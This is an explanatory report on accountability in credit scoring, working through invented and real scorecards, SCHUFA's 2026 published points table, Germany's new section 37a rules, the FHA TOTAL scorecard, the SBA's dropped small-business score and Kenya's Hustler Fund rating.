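# Algorithmic accountability in public-sector credit scoring: published specifications, bias tests and redress

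## Credit scores and who answers for them

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay. Lenders use it to decide whether to lend and on what terms, and landlords and phone companies use similar scores to choose tenants and customers. Scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large American shops and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest US banks and card issuers had adopted it, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Some governments now calculate scores themselves. Others prescribe or approve a private company's score, or leave scoring to private companies and regulate them.

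The operator of a score usually publishes some information about it, such as which facts count and how heavily, what the score is for, how accurate it is and what its limits are. Together, these statements form the score's published specification. Whether the score meets that specification, and who has to act when it does not, depends on how it is produced and how many organisations are involved.

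### How a scorecard works

A scorecard is a scoring model that gives points for each fact about a person and adds them up. The model builder takes a sample of past loans, notes what the records showed about each borrower at the start, and sorts the loans into "goods" and "bads" by how they turned out. Most people repay, so bads are scarce. The Federal Reserve Board reports a traditional rule of thumb that a sample needs at least 1,500 of them.

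The builder of a credit score chooses what counts as a "bad" outcome. Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, the most widely used American score, published default rates that counted a payment at least ninety days late, or something comparably serious such as bankruptcy, as bad. A builder who set the threshold at thirty days would get a different model from the same borrowers, and a higher default rate at every score. The rate also depends on how long borrowers are followed, typically 18 to 24 months for general-purpose scores, so a default rate is close to meaningless without both its definition of bad and its time window.

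Next the builder turns the records into characteristics, typically keeping eight to fifteen out of hundreds of candidates, and divides each into ranges. A statistical method called logistic regression then finds the weights that best fit the logarithm of the odds of repayment, where the odds are the number of people who repay for each one who defaults. It fits all the weights together because the characteristics overlap. People who miss payments often have credit cards near their limit, for example, and weighting each characteristic separately would count the same problem twice. The builder checks the result on a "hold-out" sample of accounts that were not used in the fitting, then rescales the weights into convenient points.

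Here is a small invented scorecard of that kind.

| Fact about the applicant | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | everyone | 520 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | none | 60 |
| | one | 20 |
| | two or more | 0 |
| Share of credit limit in use | below 50% | 40 |
| | 50% to 90% | 20 |
| | above 90% | 0 |
| Age of oldest account | five years or more | 20 |
| | under five years | 0 |

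On this card 520 points stand for even odds, and every further 20 points double the odds of repayment:

score = 520 + 20 × log₂(odds)

Credit score points can be added because they are on a logarithmic scale. Each fact about an applicant multiplies the odds of repayment, which is equivalent to adding logarithms. A clean record scores 40 points more than a record with one missed payment, which means the odds are four times as high.

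An applicant with one missed payment, a card at 60% of its limit and an account eight years old scores 520 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 580, which corresponds to odds of repayment of 8 to 1. The model therefore predicts that one in nine such applicants, about 11%, will default.

A credit score leads to a decision only when a lender applies a cut-off, which each lender sets according to how much risk it wants to carry. A lender with a cut-off of 600 refuses this applicant, while one with a cut-off of 580 accepts. If the missed payment was a clerical mistake, the correct score is 620, with a predicted default rate of 3%, and both lenders would have accepted.

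Real systems are more elaborate but follow the same sequence of past records, a definition of default, a fitted model and a cut-off. The classic FICO model of 2007 consisted of ten scorecards for different sections of the population. According to the World Bank's guidance on digital finance, many digital lenders now feed transaction data and behavioural variables into algorithms whose outputs are hard or impossible to explain to a borrower.

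### The chain from payment record to decision

In the United States, five parties are involved when a late payment leads to a refused loan. A bank, card issuer or debt collector, which American law calls a furnisher, reports the payment to a credit bureau. The bureau collects reports from many furnishers and sells them. A score developer designs the scoring model. A lender buys the score and applies its own cut-off, and a regulator oversees some or all of the others.

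No US law requires companies to report to credit bureaus, and those that do may report to only one, as Cooper (2023) explains in *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues*, an overview for the US Congress. The three big bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, therefore hold different files on the same person, who generally never chose to take part. Scores differ further because each scoring firm chooses its own inputs and weights, which it keeps secret.

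The lender is the easiest of the five to reach. It made the decision, and when it refuses credit it must send an adverse action notice, a letter giving its reasons. If it relied on a credit report, it must also name the bureau and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it.

The bureau can help with a narrower matter, the accuracy of the file. It must investigate a disputed entry free of charge. Equifax alone handles about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the *Consent Order* (2025), its settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance. For most disputes about a debt, though, Equifax sent the furnisher (commonly the person's own bank or card company) a form with one or two codes for the complaint and accepted the two-digit code that came back. In practice the furnisher, which also has a duty to investigate,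 often decides the dispute.

The score developer is the hardest party to hold accountable. Fair Isaac designs the FICO models, but the bureaus run them on their own files, so a complaint to Fair Isaac goes to a company that neither keeps the disputed record nor made the decision. Refused applicants therefore have the least contact with the company that knows how the points were set. Regulators do take complaints, and in 2022 more than three quarters of the complaints the CFPB received were about credit reporting.

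One organization can fill several roles in credit scoring. In Germany, the private credit bureau SCHUFA both keeps the records and calculates the score. A bank that builds a model from its own customers' accounts is the furnisher, developer and lender.

### Lender, approver, regulator: the state's part

A government that lends money or guarantees loans can score applicants itself. Refused applicants then dispute the decision with a public body rather than a bank. An older report from the IBM Center for The Business of Government recommended that the US government's own credit programmes use scoring, partly because private lenders with good scores would otherwise pick out the creditworthy borrowers and leave the programmes with the rest.

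A state can also prescribe or approve a score that a private company owns. The clearest American case is the mortgage market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy home loans from lenders, so lenders use the scores they accept. A 2018 law directs their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for validating and approving credit score models, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models* (2026). In April 2026 the agency announced in *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) that the two companies were moving to two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. The latter comes from a firm that the three big credit bureaus founded together.

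Liezel Once (2026) reports in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* that VantageScore has been open to all lenders selling to the two companies since September 2026, while the target for FICO 10T is September 2028. In the same article, an executive at a large mortgage lender describes borrowers with a FICO score of about 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a gap that can save them thousands of dollars. This is an anecdote from someone with a commercial interest in lending, and a loan originator also quoted in the article warns that people with long credit files may do worse on VantageScore. The two scores can differ even when each is correct by its own formula, and a borrower cannot tell from official approval of both which one describes the risk better.

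Lastly, a state can leave scores in private hands and regulate them, as happens with SCHUFA's score and most American scores outside the mortgage market. The regulator sets rules on data, discrimination and explanations but does not choose the model. The strength of this oversight varies. The World Bank judges that regulators should in principle police the design of lending algorithms but mostly do not, because they find the task too technical and are afraid to act.

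One government may have all of these roles at once, for different loans. Its role matters to an applicant because it determines whether the public authority is the opposing party in a dispute, the body that vouched for the score, or an adjudicator.

### Three claims inside one specification

A score performs as described if the operator calculates it as stated, it predicts default as stated, and it treats groups of people as stated. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and a score can pass on one and fail on another.

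Calculation is the simplest to test. Given the facts and the points, anyone can redo the sum, and one person's data are enough to expose a mistake. A large-scale error began on 17 March 2022, when Equifax changed the code on a server that fed scoring models such as FICO's. Until 8 April, the server worked out some date-dependent facts, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. According to Equifax's analysis, which the CFPB cites, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

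To see the effect of such a fault on the invented scorecard, suppose a missed payment passed the two-year mark last week, but the server still counts back from a date last month. The applicant loses 40 points and falls from 620 to 580, below the stricter lender's cut-off. The points table and the statistics behind it are sound, so a study of the model's accuracy based on correctly calculated scores would have had the same result and would not have helped this applicant. The people whose scores Equifax understated could not have caught the error by redoing the calculation either, because the formula is a trade secret. Where the formula is public, redoing the calculation can reveal faulty arithmetic but not a false entry in the file.

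A credit score predicts how often a group of people will default. If the scorecard is right, about 11 in 100 people who score 580 will default within the stated period, and checking this means following many of them. One person who was refused at 580 and has never missed a payment since doesn't prove the model wrong, because about 89 in 100 people with that score were predicted to repay. The ranking of borrowers can also stay accurate when the predicted rates do not. In a recession, defaults might double at every score. People with higher scores would still default less often, so the ranking would hold, but every predicted rate would be too low, even with each score calculated correctly. Developers refit their models every couple of years partly for this reason.

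Testing claims about groups also requires a record of who belongs to which group, and American credit files do not contain race or sex. For the 2007 report, staff at the Federal Reserve Board therefore matched 301,536 anonymous credit records with personal data from the Social Security Administration, and compared the records of June 2003 with those of December 2004. Within every group, people with higher scores fell into serious arrears less often. However, black borrowers on average fell into arrears more often than their scores implied, and Asian, married and foreign-born borrowers less often. The scores would therefore have met a requirement that higher scores mean lower risk within each group, but not a requirement that a given score means the same risk for everyone.

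Black and Hispanic people also had lower scores on average than white and Asian people. The staff had no figures on wealth or employment and could not fully explain the differences. The data are also more than twenty years old, so they cannot be used to estimate the size of any gap in today's scores. The staff found that the model probably lowered recent immigrants' scores because their short credit histories looked like those of young people, who repay less reliably. On the invented card, the line for the oldest account would lower recent immigrants' scores in the same way.

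Whether such a gap is unlawful is a separate question. The law forbids discrimination based on certain traits, such as sex or race, which are called protected characteristics. For credit in the United States, these also include religion, national origin, marital status and age, though a score may use age in restricted ways.

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, and direct discrimination is a closely related concept in European law. A scorecard that subtracted 20 points from women's scores would be a clear example.

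A neutral rule has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Giving applicants points for an old account might be open to challenge on this ground if it disadvantages people of some national origins more than others. The outcome would then depend largely on how much the lender needs those points to predict default.

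For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how the financial industry tests for discrimination. They point out that fair lending law in the United States covers institutions that provide credit directly but not vendors of credit scores. A bank that buys a score is therefore responsible for discrimination in its lending, even though someone else owns the formula. The extent of that responsibility is disputed. After the interviews, the CFPB removed disparate impact from its main lending rule, but Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the underlying statute as forbidding disparate impact.

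## What a published score formula lets people check

Operators can disclose four things about how they calculate a score: which facts count, how much weight each broad category carries, how many points each fact earns, and the program code. Each further disclosure lets outsiders catch mistakes they could not see before. In March 2026 SCHUFA published a complete points table for its new score, and the first months of its use give some idea of which questions people can settle with such a table.

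### From a list of inputs to working code

If only a list of inputs is published, people can object to inputs that should not count and look for false entries of the kinds listed. SCHUFA describes its older industry-specific scores this way, naming types of data such as previous payment defaults and credit use, but not their weights. People cannot tell from such a list how many points a false entry took off their score, or even whether a long-held credit card raises or lowers it. *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, a position paper from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), calls on credit bureaus to disclose how strongly each factor affects the score and in which direction.

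Fair Isaac publishes category weights for its FICO scores: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for the length of the credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. Borrowers can see that paying on time generally matters more than opening a new card, but they cannot calculate their scores, because the percentages do not show how many points a borrower loses for one late payment.

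With a full points table, people can calculate their own score and compare it with the one they were given. If the two do not match, the operator has made a mistake, used other data or applied a rule that the table leaves out. Journalists and consumer groups can also calculate scores for invented people to see how a house move or a first credit card changes the score, without needing anyone's data.

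Working code specifies rules that a table tends to leave vague, such as how to count days, and a programmer can run it on thousands of invented credit files. But the operator may use a different version from the one it published. Published model code also would not have exposed the 2022 Equifax error, which arose before the data reached the models.

### The twelve criteria of the SCHUFA score

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. It introduced its new score on 17 March 2026. According to *The new SCHUFA score*, a customer guide from the bank BBVA, the new score uses twelve criteria in place of about 250 data points. SCHUFA adds up the points for these criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. Consumers and companies now see the same number, and SCHUFA promises that people will be able to work it out themselves "without any statistical expertise".

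The table below gives the range and main steps for each criterion. Most of these figures come from SCHUFA's pages. For revolving credit, new instalment loans and remaining loan terms, the table uses figures that Jäger took from SCHUFA's website two days after the launch (*Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, 2026).

| Criterion | Points | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | none 264; settled 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two |
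| Oldest bank contract | 0–69 | under three months 0; one year 12; four years 23; ten years 49; 20 years 69; no contract 18 |
| Oldest credit card | 0–81 | under six months 0; one year 23; five years 59; ten years 74; 15 years 81; no card 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | up to seven months 0; then 6; tenth year 63; 15 years 75; 20 years 94 |
| Newest revolving credit | 0–36 | under one year 0; over two years, or none, 36 |
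| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | none 117; one 82; two 44; three or more 0 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | none or one 99; two 71; three 40; four or more 0 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | none 66; three or more 0 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | no loan, or at most three years left, 61; over six years 0 |
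| Instalment loan status | 0–19 | running or badly ended 0; no loan 9; repaid 19 |
| Property loan, or guarantee for one | 0–55 | no 0; yes 55 |
| Identity check reported to SCHUFA | 0–38 | no 0; yes 38 |

The highest values add up to 999 and the lowest to 100, so the table at least matches the scale. Expatica's *Credit score in Germany*, a guide for foreign residents, lists the labels for the totals: "outstanding" from 776, "good" from 709, "acceptable" from 642 and "sufficient" below that.

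SCHUFA calculates no score for people with an unresolved payment default, so those with the most serious entries have no score to check against the published points. It tells the enquiring company only that one or more defaults exist. A company may report an unpaid bill as a default if, among other conditions, the customer has not disputed it and has received at least two written reminders. Once the customer pays, the entry stays on file for three years as a settled default. SCHUFA also calculates no score for minors, or for people who have no bank contract and have been known to it for less than six months.

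The table also lets readers test a claim about category weights. SCHUFA states that enquiries made up 40% of its previous score for banks and make up around 20% of the new one. The two enquiry criteria can contribute 216 of 999 points, or 22%, which is consistent with the new figure. Their share is 24% if measured against the 899-point spread between the worst and best scores. The choice of method matters more for payment defaults, which account for 26% of the maximum total but only 18% of the spread, because even a recently settled default earns 100 points. Defaults therefore weigh more than enquiries by the first method and less by the second, so a category weight means little unless the operator explains how it calculated it. Nobody outside SCHUFA can check the old 40% by either method without the old formula.

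### One person's sum

Take an invented consumer who has no payment defaults on file. She opened her current account ten years ago, got her credit card five years ago and moved into her flat eight months ago. In the past year no bank has enquired about her, and one online shop has. She has never had revolving credit, an instalment loan or a property loan, and her bank has reported checking her identity. In the order of the table, her score is:

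264 + 49 + 59 + 6 + 36 + 117 + 99 + 66 + 61 + 9 + 0 + 38 = 804

Suppose that four shops enquired about her during the year, each more than 28 days after the last. Her points for that criterion would fall from 99 to 0 and her total score would fall to 705, taking her from "outstanding" to "acceptable" even if she paid every bill on time. SCHUFA justifies the deduction by observing that people with several enquiries default more often. It also explains that each company decides for itself whether to enquire, and may do so because a customer is new or places a large order. She therefore has only partial control over her score, and may not know that it has changed.

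Her sum also depends on a rule outside the table, under which several enquiries within 28 days count only once. If the four came on days 1, 20, 40 and 60, SCHUFA might open a 28-day window with the first enquiry and another with the third, which makes two enquiries and a score of 776. Or it might join each enquiry to the previous one because less than 28 days separate them, which makes one enquiry and a score of 804. The published rule fits both readings, and working code would show which one SCHUFA uses. According to SCHUFA's page on payment defaults, an enquiry from a debt collector also lowers the score for twelve months, but the steps listed there do not show by how much.

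Where the rules are clear, people can use the table to find effects that few would guess. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card and none to people who have had their first card for less than six months. The application takes off another 35 points, because SCHUFA gives 82 points instead of 117 for one enquiry or new contract. A first credit card can therefore lower a score by 59 points at once. A year later, the application no longer counts and SCHUFA gives 23 points for the card, still one fewer than for having no card.

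A consumer may also correctly calculate a score that the lender never saw. Jäger reports that about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners were to use the new score at first and half by the end of 2026, with banks following only in 2028, although BBVA already uses it. Until the changeover is complete, a bank can refuse someone based on an older score whose inputs SCHUFA has disclosed, but not their weights. Banks also apply their own criteria, including income.

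### The complaints of spring 2026

In June, three months after the launch, the consumer federation vzbv published *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review of cases that people had brought to consumer advice centres between March and May. The review is qualitative because the centres write up especially striking cases. vzbv states in a footnote that the review cannot show how common such problems are among people who seek advice or in the whole population.

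Some people complained that their rating fell with the changeover although their finances had not changed. One had more than 300,000 euros available, no debts and a score of 695. None of the twelve criteria covers savings or income, so 695 may be the correct score under the specification. Another person's rating had risen under the old system and fell sharply a day later under the new one. People cannot use the points table to explain a drop of that kind, because only one of the two formulas is public.

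Other complaints concerned particular criteria, such as the points that people lose when they move house or switch banks. People lose points for switching partly because SCHUFA deletes trouble-free current accounts and credit cards from its files as soon as the provider reports that the contract has ended. Someone whose only bank contract is a ten-year-old current account therefore loses 49 points by moving to a cheaper bank, and another 35 for the new account. vzbv sees a conflict here with data protection rules, which don't allow a bureau to count ended contracts indefinitely, and notes that SCHUFA says it is working on solutions.

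SCHUFA's answers to individuals were less helpful, according to the accounts they gave the advice centres. It told one person who asked for a review that the score was correct and could not change, and gave another only a general explanation of the method. A third had written in early April and was still waiting in May. A fourth disputed the age that SCHUFA had recorded for a home address. SCHUFA did not explain where the date came from and would correct it only if the person presented an official certificate, which they would have had to pay for. That person could at least see from the points table that the error might lower the score by up to 94 points.

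A 22-year-old objected that the score treats ordinary facts of being young as risks. Jäger reports SCHUFA's response that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "outstanding" score. The table makes this plausible, since a 22-year-old with a four-year-old current account, a verified identity, a brand-new address, no credit card, no loans and no enquiries scores 737, which is "good". A single application for another account lowers that to 702, which is only "acceptable". Only SCHUFA can count how many young people are in either position.

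None of the cases that vzbv quotes shows that SCHUFA added up the points wrongly. People disputed the data and the choice of criteria, and complained that they didn't get a specific answer. This is weak evidence that the table works for the narrow purpose of checking sums, since few of the people quoted seem to have tried to check them.

### Why a correct sum is not enough

Recalculating a score from a published formula shows whether the points were added correctly, but not how well the score predicts default. Suppose SCHUFA reversed its address scale, giving 94 points to people who had just moved and none to those who had stayed for 20 years. Every consumer could still recalculate their score and get the same total as SCHUFA. But if SCHUFA is right that people who have recently moved run into payment difficulties more often, the reversed score would predict default less well than the real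 one.

Unlike the invented scorecard, SCHUFA's pages on the score and its criteria do not tie points to odds of repayment. They give no default rate for a score of 804 or 705, and do not define which kind of default the score predicts or over what period. They also give no measure of accuracy and name no outside body that has tested the score. SCHUFA supports the individual criteria with general statements but no figures. For example, it refers to statistics showing that people with property loans are less likely to default. vzbv ends its review with open questions for lawmakers, including how to secure the quality and validity of the data and models.

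Some of this evidence cannot exist yet. If SCHUFA follows borrowers for the usual 18 to 24 months, it will not be able to compare the March 2026 scores with actual payments until sometime between September 2027 and March 2028. Until then, the best available test is to apply the new table to old records, which only SCHUFA and others with access to those records can do.

Being able to add up the points does not show that the score is fair. SCHUFA states that age, sex, origin and name do not enter the score. But no 22-year-old can have had a credit card for 15 years or a bank loan for 20, so young people cannot earn full points on those two criteria however reliably they pay. One way to judge whether this is unfair is to compare how often young and older people with the same score default, but the points table does not include default rates.

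### What section 37a adds

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which has applied since 20 November 2026, regulates the inputs to credit scores and gives people a right to some information about how meaningful a score is. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee recommended the section on 15 April in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), which contains the wording and the reasons for it. The committee expected the section to affect about a dozen companies. The official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the amending act, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), in May.

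Subsection 2, in the committee's version, bars the following inputs:

- especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin
- age, sex and name
- data from the use of social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- address data

Companies may not score minors or use a score for other purposes. They must be able to prove, by a scientifically recognised statistical method, that the inputs they may still use are relevant to the behaviour being predicted. SCHUFA, for example, awards 38 points for a reported identity check, so it would have to show that the check helps to predict payment. The previous law already contained this requirement, which is modest because an input can be relevant even if the score as a whole predicts poorly. Companies do not have to disclose the proof to the people they score, so consumers will probably depend on an authority or a court to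 ask for it.

Under subsection 3, a bureau's score may count an unpaid debt only if the debt is well established. A court judgment or the debtor's express acknowledgement is enough. An undisputed bill also qualifies if the debtor has received two written reminders, at least four weeks have passed since the first, and the debtor has been warned about the possible entry. SCHUFA's own conditions for recording a default largely match this last case.

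Under subsection 4, people can ask a company for information about their scores, and it must normally reply within a month. It must disclose the personal data and criteria it used, the weighting of those that influence the score most, the scores it has produced and who received them. It must keep this information for a year. Among the four degrees of disclosure, this falls between category weights and a full points table, and the company has to give it only to the person who asks. SCHUFA's public table gives more detail about weights.

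The law also requires the company to explain how informative the particular score is, which the table does not do. The committee suggests stating a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who repay from people who default, and comparing the person's score with those of other parts of the population. A Gini coefficient describes the whole model, so the consumers with 804 and 705 points would receive the same figure. It would help them compare SCHUFA with another bureau, but to learn what their own scores mean, they would need the share of people with similar scores who went on to default.

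In the committee, the AfD party argued that the section is long but will have little effect. European data protection law separately allows automated decisions to which a person has explicitly consented, and the party expects borrowers to agree to the use of barred data in return for better terms. The committee confirmed in its explanation that this exception still applies. But subsection 2 sets conditions for producing or using such scores at all, which suggests that consent would not make it legal to use barred data. The courts may have to decide which reading is correct.

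### The address criterion

The ban on address data conflicts with the score of March 2026, which awards up to 94 points for time spent at the current address. Under the old law, companies could use address data as long as a score was not based on them alone. The Bundestag committee concluded that this rule took too little account of the risk of discrimination and could be circumvented, and it banned the use of address data without exception.

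Neither the text nor the committee's reasons mention length of residence, but the wording seems closer to a ban that covers it. SCHUFA can work out the eight months only from a stored address and its date, and a ban without exceptions leaves little room for data derived from addresses. One can still argue that length of residence is allowed, because the ban is aimed at discrimination by neighbourhood and eight months in a flat reveals nothing about where the flat is.

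SCHUFA's description of the criterion dates from before the ban took effect, and it is unclear whether SCHUFA still uses the criterion. If SCHUFA removed it and changed nothing else, the highest possible score would fall from 999 to 905. The invented consumer would lose 6 points, and a neighbour who has lived in the building for 20 years would lose 94. Lenders would then have to adjust their cut-offs, unless SCHUFA redistributed the points. Anyone with a SCHUFA score can now find out whether the criterion is still used by requesting the criteria under subsection 4.

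### Gaming and trade secrets

Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) reported that SCHUFA used to keep its formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation. The worry is statistically sound, because a model builder measures how enquiries relate to defaults among people who mostly do not know that enquiries count. Once they know, someone in financial trouble can make several applications within 28 days and look like a person who made one, so the count loses some of its value as a warning. SCHUFA's *Can I improve my scores* now publicly recommends applying for new products within a limited period, taking out one large loan rather than several small ones and keeping contracts for the long term.

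The table roughly shows how much room there is for such tactics. People can change their score on the two enquiry criteria, worth 216 points, through timing alone. The 264 points for a record without defaults are harder to game, because keeping them requires paying one's bills, and a person who does that for the sake of the score has become a better risk. Another 244 points, for old contracts, old cards and a settled address, take up to 20 years to collect.

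Disclosure can also change the behaviour of people who have nothing to hide. Some people in vzbv's review felt forced to consider their score before changing providers. If the formula had stayed secret, any penalty for switching would still have applied, but people would not have worried about it or stayed with an expensive bank to avoid it. To test whether gaming has weakened the score, SCHUFA could compare how well enquiries predicted default before and after it published the points. Old records cannot show this, because the people in them had not seen the formula, so the first real evidence will come with the payment data of 2027 and 2028.

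The trade-secret objection is strongest for companies that sell only formulas. A competitor that copies SCHUFA's table cannot score anyone with it without SCHUFA's records of 68 million people. Fair Isaac, whose models run on other companies' files, would give away much more of its business by publishing its formulas. But companies in the European Union can no longer cite business secrets to refuse all explanation, following rulings by the European Court of Justice.

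Publication may have made the score less accurate. SCHUFA simplified its formula to make it public, and some of the roughly 250 data points it dropped may have helped to predict default. If so, lenders that use the new score will turn away more people who would have repaid and accept more who will not. SCHUFA could settle this by publishing how well the old and new scores rank the same past borrowers.

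## Credit scores that governments run or prescribe

SCHUFA, a private company, discloses more about its formula than the US and Kenyan governments do about the scores in their own lending programmes. Those governments mainly publish rules, such as which applicants a lender must score and what must happen after a bad result. Such rules can protect an applicant even when the formula is secret, as long as someone enforces them and the records behind the score are sound.

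### The FHA's mortgage scorecard

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures home loans made by private lenders and covers the lender's loss if the borrower defaults. Before 2003, lenders assessed these borrowers by hand or with software from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The algorithms in that software were "known only to the developers and not to FHA", according to HUD's *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2003), the rule that introduced a replacement. HUD spent four years building that replacement.

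The replacement, TOTAL ("Technology Open To Approved Lenders"), is an equation that estimates the likelihood of default from the borrower's credit history and application. The lender's underwriting software sends the data to TOTAL and passes the result back to the lender with explanatory messages. At first, lenders could choose whether to use it. According to its current web page, *TOTAL Scorecard*, HUD now requires a score for every ordinary FHA mortgage except simplified refinancings and loans that a buyer takes over from a seller.

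TOTAL returns either "accept" or "refer". If the result is "accept", the FHA will insure the loan without a manual review unless its handbook requires one. If the result is "refer", an underwriter at a lender authorised to approve FHA loans has to examine the application.

A "refer" must lead to manual underwriting before the lender can reject the applicant. The 2003 rule also forbids lenders to use TOTAL's results as the basis for rejecting any applicant. The web page is weaker because it only bars decisions based "solely" on the assessment, which would let a lender count a "refer" as one reason among several. An applicant in a dispute would do better to cite the 2003 rule, since a regulation outranks a web page.

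Manual underwriting can still end in a refusal. The current regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, makes the lender "solely responsible for the underwriting decision", so a lender cannot attribute a refusal to HUD's TOTAL system. If a lender breaks the rules on using TOTAL, HUD can withdraw its access after 30 days' notice, although an appeal suspends the penalty. The penalty may deter violations, but it does not provide a loan to an applicant who was refused.

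The standards for manual review are in a public handbook, and HUD has sometimes published rules that apply regardless of TOTAL's result. For example, HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013) required lenders to underwrite a loan manually if the applicant's credit score was below 620 and debt payments exceeded 43% of income. Someone with a score of 610, a monthly income of $5,000 and debt payments of $2,200 (44% of income) could work out that the rule applied. The underwriter then had to record and document any compensating factors that justified approval.

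Outsiders cannot do the same for TOTAL itself. An archived 2012 edition of HUD's developer's guide lists, in an appendix, the data elements that underwriting software exchanges with the scorecard, but HUD does not publish the weights or the threshold between "accept" and "refer". The rule also forbids lenders and software vendors to reverse engineer the algorithm, because HUD says such tampering might make the scorecard inaccurate. This is a poor argument against working out the formula from its results, which would leave the equation unchanged. A better argument is that a lender that knew the threshold could adjust an application until it passed. Only approved lenders and their software can query TOTAL, so a journalist cannot submit invented applicants and compare the results.

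The handbook section *Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015) describes a findings report that accompanies each result and identifies the credit report used. An applicant who learns which credit report was used can still check it for false entries.

HUD itself tested the scorecard and asserted in its 2003 rule that TOTAL predicted late payment on FHA loans better than any other method then available, but it gave no figures. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the loan data behind TOTAL were about twelve years old when HUD introduced it, and recommended regular updates. One of HUD's declared aims was to discourage unlawful discrimination, but neither its rules on TOTAL nor its web page contains a bias test, such as a comparison of "refer" rates or default rates by race or sex. The public had 60 days to comment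 in 2003 and 2004, but HUD received no comments, as it noted in the final version, *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2004).

### A small-business score that the government dropped

The Small Business Administration (SBA) guarantees bank loans to small firms. Until this year, it required applications for smaller loans under its main programme, 7(a), to begin with a screening by FICO's Small Business Scoring Service, a private scoring system. The minimum score rose to 165 in June 2025, according to Detweiler and Verbeck, who write for Nav, a company that sells credit services to businesses. Owners could know the minimum score but not how FICO calculated theirs.

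The SBA stopped using the score for 7(a) loans of up to $350,000 on 1 March 2026, as it had announced in January in *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026). The SBA official Dianna Seaborn told lenders that "you cannot satisfy repayment ability with a score," according to *SBA 7(a) Connect Call Recap* in the trade publication Coleman Report. She described the change as a return to the statute, which requires evidence that a firm's cash flow can support the loan.

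Under the requirements Seaborn presented, a firm's cash flow in its last financial year had to be at least 1.10 times its debt payments. A bakery with debt payments of $10,000 a year would need $11,000 in cash flow. Its owner can calculate the ratio from the accounts and dispute a wrong figure, which was impossible with the FICO score. On 20 February, before the change took effect, the SBA issued supplemental guidance. According to the lenders' association NAGGL, this guidance replaced the January requirements, so the February notice is the relevant one for a firm applying now.

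Although the prescribed score has ended, the January notice allowed lenders to use their own internal credit models, subject to conditions, as NAGGL reported at the time. Where they do, many private formulas with different cut-offs replace the single prescribed one, and a refused firm has to ask its own lender how the model works. Neither the SBA nor FICO appears to have published a test of the old score by the race or sex of business owners, and the score's withdrawal makes such a test less likely.

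### Kenya's Hustler Fund

The Hustler Fund is a Kenyan state scheme that has offered small loans since November 2022. Borrowers apply by dialling a code or using an app, and the money arrives in their mobile wallet. Personal loans range from 100 to 50,000 shillings, and 5% of each loan goes into savings, according to the Hustler Fund's *FAQs*. The government counted 28 million borrowers by July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

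President William Ruto introduced the current rating in December 2024 and called it the borrowers' "new collateral", allAfrica reported. It has nine bands, from A1 (highest) to C3 (lowest). Borrowers can improve their rating by borrowing regularly, repaying on time and saving, according to Hustler Fund's official description, *Hustler Rating*. Late payment, default and inactivity can lower it. People in category C get smaller loans, and those who repeatedly miss payments can lose access altogether. Only borrowers in categories A and B qualify for the Bridge Loan, a larger loan for regular borrowers. In November 2026 Ruto announced Bridge Loans of up to 150,000 shillings for 4.5 million people, according to allAfrica.

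The Fund publishes no weights or thresholds, so borrowers cannot calculate their band. Someone who repays on day 20, for example, cannot tell how that will affect their rating. The rating's launch announcement promised better access for people who repay within 14 days. The 2022 loan terms, as quoted by Techweez (2022), allowed the Fund to review a borrower's rating if the loan was still unpaid on day 30. The rating page warns that even a short delay can lower a rating by "a notch", but doesn't say when a delay begins or whether a notch means one band.

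The criteria also leave some doubt about what the rating measures. The Hustler Fund rewards frequent borrowing, whereas SCHUFA takes points off for new credit, and someone who repays a Hustler Fund loan and does not need another may get a lower rating. The Fund learns more about a borrower from regular repayment than from a single loan, so the rule may help prediction, but it also gives people a reason to borrow money they do not need. Category C includes both newcomers and people who have struggled to repay, so a bank cannot tell from the letter alone which kind of borrower it has.

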